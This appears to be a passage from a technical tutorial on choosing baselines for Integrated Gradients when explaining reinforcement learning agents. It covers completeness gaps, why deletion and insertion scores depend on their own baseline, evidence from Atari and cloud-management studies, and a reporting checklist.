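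Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, found that their agents sometimes valued a screen of solid black or random noise more highly than the real screen. Similarly, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, filled whole images with common baselines and found that an image classifier still predicted a class confidently for most of these baselines.

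The user still has to decode the baseline into the state it represents, even if the network's output for it is ordinary, because an impossible state can get an ordinary value by chance.

### Check the completeness gap

For the lander at (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the all-zero baseline, completeness requires the attributions to sum to −35. Using evenly spaced points, the sum is −33.5 with 10 points, −34.7 with 50 and −34.85 with 100, so doubling the number of points halves the gap from −35.

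If the gap does not shrink, the code usually has a bug. It may attribute one action's Q-value but check the sum against another's, or it may normalise the baseline in one place but not in the other.

Captum, a library of attribution methods for the PyTorch framework, uses 50 points by default and returns the gap only on request, so users can easily miss it. They should compare the gap with the smallest attribution they intend to interpret. A gap of 0.3 hardly matters for an attribution of −22.5, but it is a seventh of the +2.1 attributed to speed when the baseline is the typical flight state.

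### Repeat with other baselines

It helps to choose the alternative baselines before seeing any results, and to separate those that provide the same comparison from those that don't. Twenty recorded flight states from the same height all provide roughly the same comparison. If the attribution for the lander's speed is positive with half of them and negative with the other half, the explanation cannot support a claim about whether speed helps. But the start of the episode and a typical flight state provide different comparisons, so the sign of the speed attribution can correctly differ between them.

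Two numbers summarise the comparison. One is the share of baselines that give a feature the same sign, excluding attributions smaller than the completeness gap. The other is the rank correlation between two lists of attributions ordered by size, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Both are more informative when calculated over a few hundred states than over one.

There is no agreed threshold for these numbers. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between different attribution methods' explanations of the same predictions was below 0.5. Before anyone calls two explanations contradictory, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both explain the same output, use the same features and baseline, and have small numerical errors.

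They also argue that dependence on the baseline is a fault only if the researcher hides the baseline or presents the result as independent of it. This is a fair defense of the method, but a reader who sees results from a single baseline can't tell how much the choice mattered, so it is worth reporting results from at least one alternative.

### Change the highlighted features in the environment

If an explanation attributes the lander's decision to fire its engine mainly to speed, then a slower lander in the same place should be less likely to fire. A researcher can test this by saving the simulator's state, lowering the speed, generating a new observation and letting the agent act. As a control, the researcher can change a feature that the explanation ranks low by a comparable amount. The network only receives states that the simulator can produce, so the result doesn't depend on how the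 network handles impossible inputs.

When a test changes an input feature, the new value should be closer to the baseline, because the attribution describes the difference between the baseline and the input. The resulting change in output need not be the same size as the attribution, as the lander example with the all-zero baseline shows.

| Change to the lander at (0.5, 0.5, 0) | New value | Difference |
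|---|---|---|
| Speed set to 0 | 80 | +15 |
| Height set to 0 | 70 | +5 |
| Both set to 0 | 100 | +35 |

The separate changes add up to 20 points, and the other 15 appear only when both features change. IG splits those 15 points equally here, so speed receives −22.5 and height −12.5. The experiment should therefore confirm the signs of the attributions and perhaps their ranking, but not their exact values.

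If the agent acts the same after the change, the explanation may be wrong, or a second feature may carry the same information, or the agent may have preferred its action too strongly for the change to alter it. Recording the action scores as well as the action helps to separate these cases.

Human interpretation is another source of error. In 2020, Atrey, Clary and Jensen ran experiments on Atari agents to test hypotheses that people had formed from saliency maps, which show how much each pixel matters. Huber and colleagues object that when such a hypothesis fails, it's unclear whether the map was wrong or the person misread it. Writing down a specific prediction before the experiment reduces this problem. The CoinRun researchers tested a prediction of this kind inside the network by editing its weights.

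### Why deletion and insertion scores cannot settle the choice

Deletion and insertion tests, the most common way to score attributions, must replace features with some value, and that value is itself a baseline. Picking the attribution baseline that scores best therefore still depends on the baseline used in the test.

The circularity is easiest to see with a linear function, where each feature xᵢ has a fixed weight wᵢ. Replacing xᵢ with rᵢ lowers the output by

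$$w_i(x_i - r_i)$$

This is also exactly the attribution that IG gives the feature from the baseline r. A deletion test gives the lowest, and therefore best, score when it removes features in order from the largest drop to the smallest. IG from the baseline r therefore always gets the best possible score when the test uses r as its replacement.

Suppose a game's value is 3 points per shield plus 1 point per coin. The agent has 1 shield and 5 coins, so the value is 8. A typical state has no shields and 4 coins.

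| Replacement used in the test | Drop for shields | Drop for coins | IG baseline that wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 5 | Zero |
| Typical state | 3 | 1 | Typical state |

The zero baseline ranks coins first, and the typical state ranks shields first. Each ranking scores better on the test that uses its own baseline for the replacement values, so the scores cannot show which comparison the user should have made.

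*Back to the Baseline* (December 2025) proves that, for a linear model, IG from a zero baseline is optimal when the test replaces features with zero, as are several related methods that rank features by wᵢxᵢ. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature, the expected change in output is wᵢ/2, because the noise averages 1/2. This change doesn't depend on xᵢ, so *Back to the Baseline* concludes that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which both rank features by wᵢ, are optimal for this test.

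That conclusion needs a correction, because adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the output. The lowest deletion score therefore comes from perturbing the features with the smallest weights first, which is the reverse of the gradient's order. The gradient's order would be optimal if the test subtracted the noise. In either case, the best order depends only on the weights, so IG loses the advantage it had with zero replacement.

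The experiments show the problem also occurs in real networks. Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on the image classifier ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They varied only the replacement in the deletion test, from single colours to noise, shuffled patches and filtered images, and the ranking of the methods changed substantially. They ran every method with the default settings of the Xplique library. The default baseline is zero, according to the library's documentation, deel-ai's *integrated gradients*, so the results for IG probably apply only to that baseline.

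Insertion gave steadier rankings than deletion across 11 replacements and 14,000 explanations, but it did so because about 80% of its score came from images that were far from anything in the training data. The test starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, so a method could do well by quickly making the picture look normal again. Most of the deletion score came from images that still resembled real ones.

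Subtracting one score from the other, as Kim and colleagues' DiffID does, doesn't solve the problem either. Picard and colleagues tested such a difference with 10 replacements and 12 methods, and the ranking still depended on the replacement.

One proposed replacement is an image optimised separately for each network until the activations feeding the network's last layer are zero. It removed information with less distortion than the usual replacements, and looked very different from one network to another. For an agent, the same optimisation could produce a state that the game never reaches, so the user would still have to interpret the result.

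In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms because they could not think of an empirical test that separated the faults of an attribution method from those of the network or of the altered inputs. The axioms do not determine the baseline, so this difficulty remains for the choice of baseline. Deletion and insertion scores are still useful for comparing two paths or two approximations from the same baseline, provided that the replacement values suit the question.

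### Evidence from Atari agents

Two studies tested attribution methods on Atari agents instead of classifiers. In *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether they could recover an agent's action from its attributions. For each feature, such as a food pellet in Pac-Man, they found the action it contributed to most. They counted each feature as a vote for that action, giving nearby features more weight, and measured how often the winning action matched the agent's.

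| Game | Occlusion | SARFA | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | IG from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, grid input | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Pac-Man, image input | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Space Invaders | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Breakout | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, and the main text gives slightly different ones for image Pac-Man and Space Invaders. Occlusion, which hides one feature at a time and measures the change in output, beat IG in every game, both in this test and in a second version that counted only features within a fixed distance. In grid Pac-Man, where the agent has four moves, IG did little better than a random guess.

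The zero baseline is a likely cause. The grid input marks the location of each game element with a one, so an all-zero input describes a maze with no food, ghosts or Pac-Man. Occlusion, by contrast, removes a single pellet and leaves an ordinary position. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their zero baseline had no meaningful interpretation and describe finding a better one as a significant challenge for reinforcement learning.

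But the baseline can't be the whole explanation, because the plain gradient and SmoothGrad don't use one and did just as badly in grid Pac-Man. Gradients may be a poor guide to inputs that are only ever 0 or 1. The voting scheme may also favour occlusion, since it measures each pellet's contribution separately. The study never ran IG from a second baseline, so it cannot show how much the zero baseline worsened IG's results.

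Huber and colleagues compared five methods that alter parts of the screen, but did not include IG. They used an insertion test that began with a black or random screen and restored the most important pixels first. The table shows results for the Pac-Man agent's Q-value, where higher is better.

| Saliency map | Test starting from black | Test starting from noise |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
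| Occlusion with grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The same method scored far better than a random map or worse than one, depending on whether its patches suited the test. SARFA showed the same pattern in Pac-Man when the researchers switched it from black to blurred patches. Occlusion showed no such reversal in Breakout. Although scores varied widely between states, these results are direct evidence from agents that a good insertion score can simply mean that the map and the test altered the screen in compatible ways.

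The study also supports choosing which output to explain before choosing a baseline. Occlusion did best at explaining the Q-value itself, while SARFA did best at explaining how far the chosen action's Q-value exceeded the average over all actions. In the Pac-Man maps the researchers examined, SARFA never highlighted the on-screen score, but the other methods often did. The score is a strong indicator of how well the game is going, but it isn't needed to choose a move.

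Neither study compared IG baselines. A limited search found no systematic comparison of IG baselines on reinforcement learning agents, although one may exist. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who tested three baselines on one language model, and from work on other kinds of network, such as Tan's comparisons on tables, digits and small photographs from CIFAR-10. Advice about baselines for agents is therefore based mostly on the IG formula, worked examples and results from other fields.

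### A study that does not name its baseline

Małota, Koperek and Funika (2023), in *Towards understanding of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents used in Cloud Resource Management*, applied IG to agents that add or remove virtual machines in a simulated data centre. The agents see seven measurements between 0 and 1, including the share of machines in use, processor load and the number of waiting jobs. The paper names neither the baseline nor an attribution library, so readers can't infer the baseline from a library's default. The tool is open source and its code may show the baseline, but readers should be able to understand the explanations without it.

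Zero is a plausible guess because the Captum library uses it when the user supplies no baseline, according to its documentation page *Integrated Gradients*. *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* says that the baseline "needs to be carefully chosen by the user", but the code runs without one. In the cloud task, an all-zero baseline would describe a data centre with no machines in use, no load and no jobs waiting.

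This would affect one of the paper's main examples. An agent removed a large machine when most machines were in use and every other measurement was close to zero. Almost all of the attribution went to the share of machines in use, and Małota and colleagues concluded confidently that this measurement drove the decision. They also justified the decision by noting that few jobs were waiting. But if the baseline was zero, the almost empty queue barely differed from it and could receive little attribution, even if the agent relied on it heavily. A baseline from a busy period could have given the queue a large attribution.

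The researchers also ranked the measurements by averaging their absolute attributions over hundreds of decisions. One measure of waiting jobs had a negligible average, so they removed it and retrained the agent, which performed about as well as before. A new agent can therefore manage without the measurement, but the original agent may still have used it, and the baseline may still have been unsuitable.

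### A demonstration that loses the signs

The online Lunar Lander demonstration *Deep Reinforcement Learning Explainability* names its two baselines, but it then makes the mistake of passing the attributions through a softmax and describing the results as interpretable probability distributions.

Softmax shares are always positive, so the sign of each attribution is lost. The next table shows softmax shares for three explanations of the earlier toy lander, all for the same state and value function.

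| Baseline | Height, speed, contact | Height after softmax | Speed after softmax | Contact after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | −12.5, −22.5, 0 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | Over 99.99% |
| Episode start | +12.5, −7.5, 0 | Over 99.99% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| Typical flight | +2.1, +2.1, 0 | 47% | 47% | 6% |

In the first row, leg contact gets nearly all the credit even though its attribution is zero, because the other two attributions are negative. Speed, which has the largest effect, comes last. The shares also depend on the scale of the rewards. If the designers divided every reward by 100, the attributions in the first row would become −0.125, −0.225 and 0, and the softmax would give 33%, 30% and 37%, even though the attributions' relative sizes would be the same.

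The demonstration's agent outputs engine settings instead of values, so its attributions are probably much smaller and the shares more even. The order would still be wrong whenever an important feature has a negative attribution. Dividing each attribution by the sum of their absolute values avoids this and keeps the signs. In the first row, it gives −36%, −64% and 0%.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It covers the model and output, the features and any changes made for display, the baseline, how the method represents absent features, the path, the axioms satisfied, the numerical error, a sanity check, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and known weaknesses. They offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

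The sanity check replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and computes the attributions again. If the attributions hardly change, they don't reflect what the agent learned. IG can fail this check unnoticed because its factor x − x′ doesn't depend on the weights, so an attribution map can keep the outline of the input even when the network is random. Huber and colleagues found that one popular method for Atari agents barely responded to random weights in the output layer because it measured changes in all the actions' outputs together. Limiting it to the chosen action fixed the problem.

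The table below gives a short version of the checklist for an agent. The example uses the toy lander, which has no learned weights to randomise.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent, state and output | Toy value function at (0.5, 0.5, 0), value 65 |
| Question | What has changed since the episode began? |
| Baseline in words, numbers and units | Start of the episode, (1, 0, 0), not normalised, value 60 |
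| Source of the baseline, and how many | First observation of the same episode, one state |
| Path and completeness gap | Straight line, exact integrals, no gap |
| Attributions and any rescaling | Height +12.5, speed −7.5, contact 0, with no rescaling |
| Results from another baseline | From typical flight, speed changes sign to +2.1 |
| Test of the explanation | Setting speed back to 0 raises the value from 65 to 80 |
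| Known weakness | Contact gets zero because it is the same in both states |
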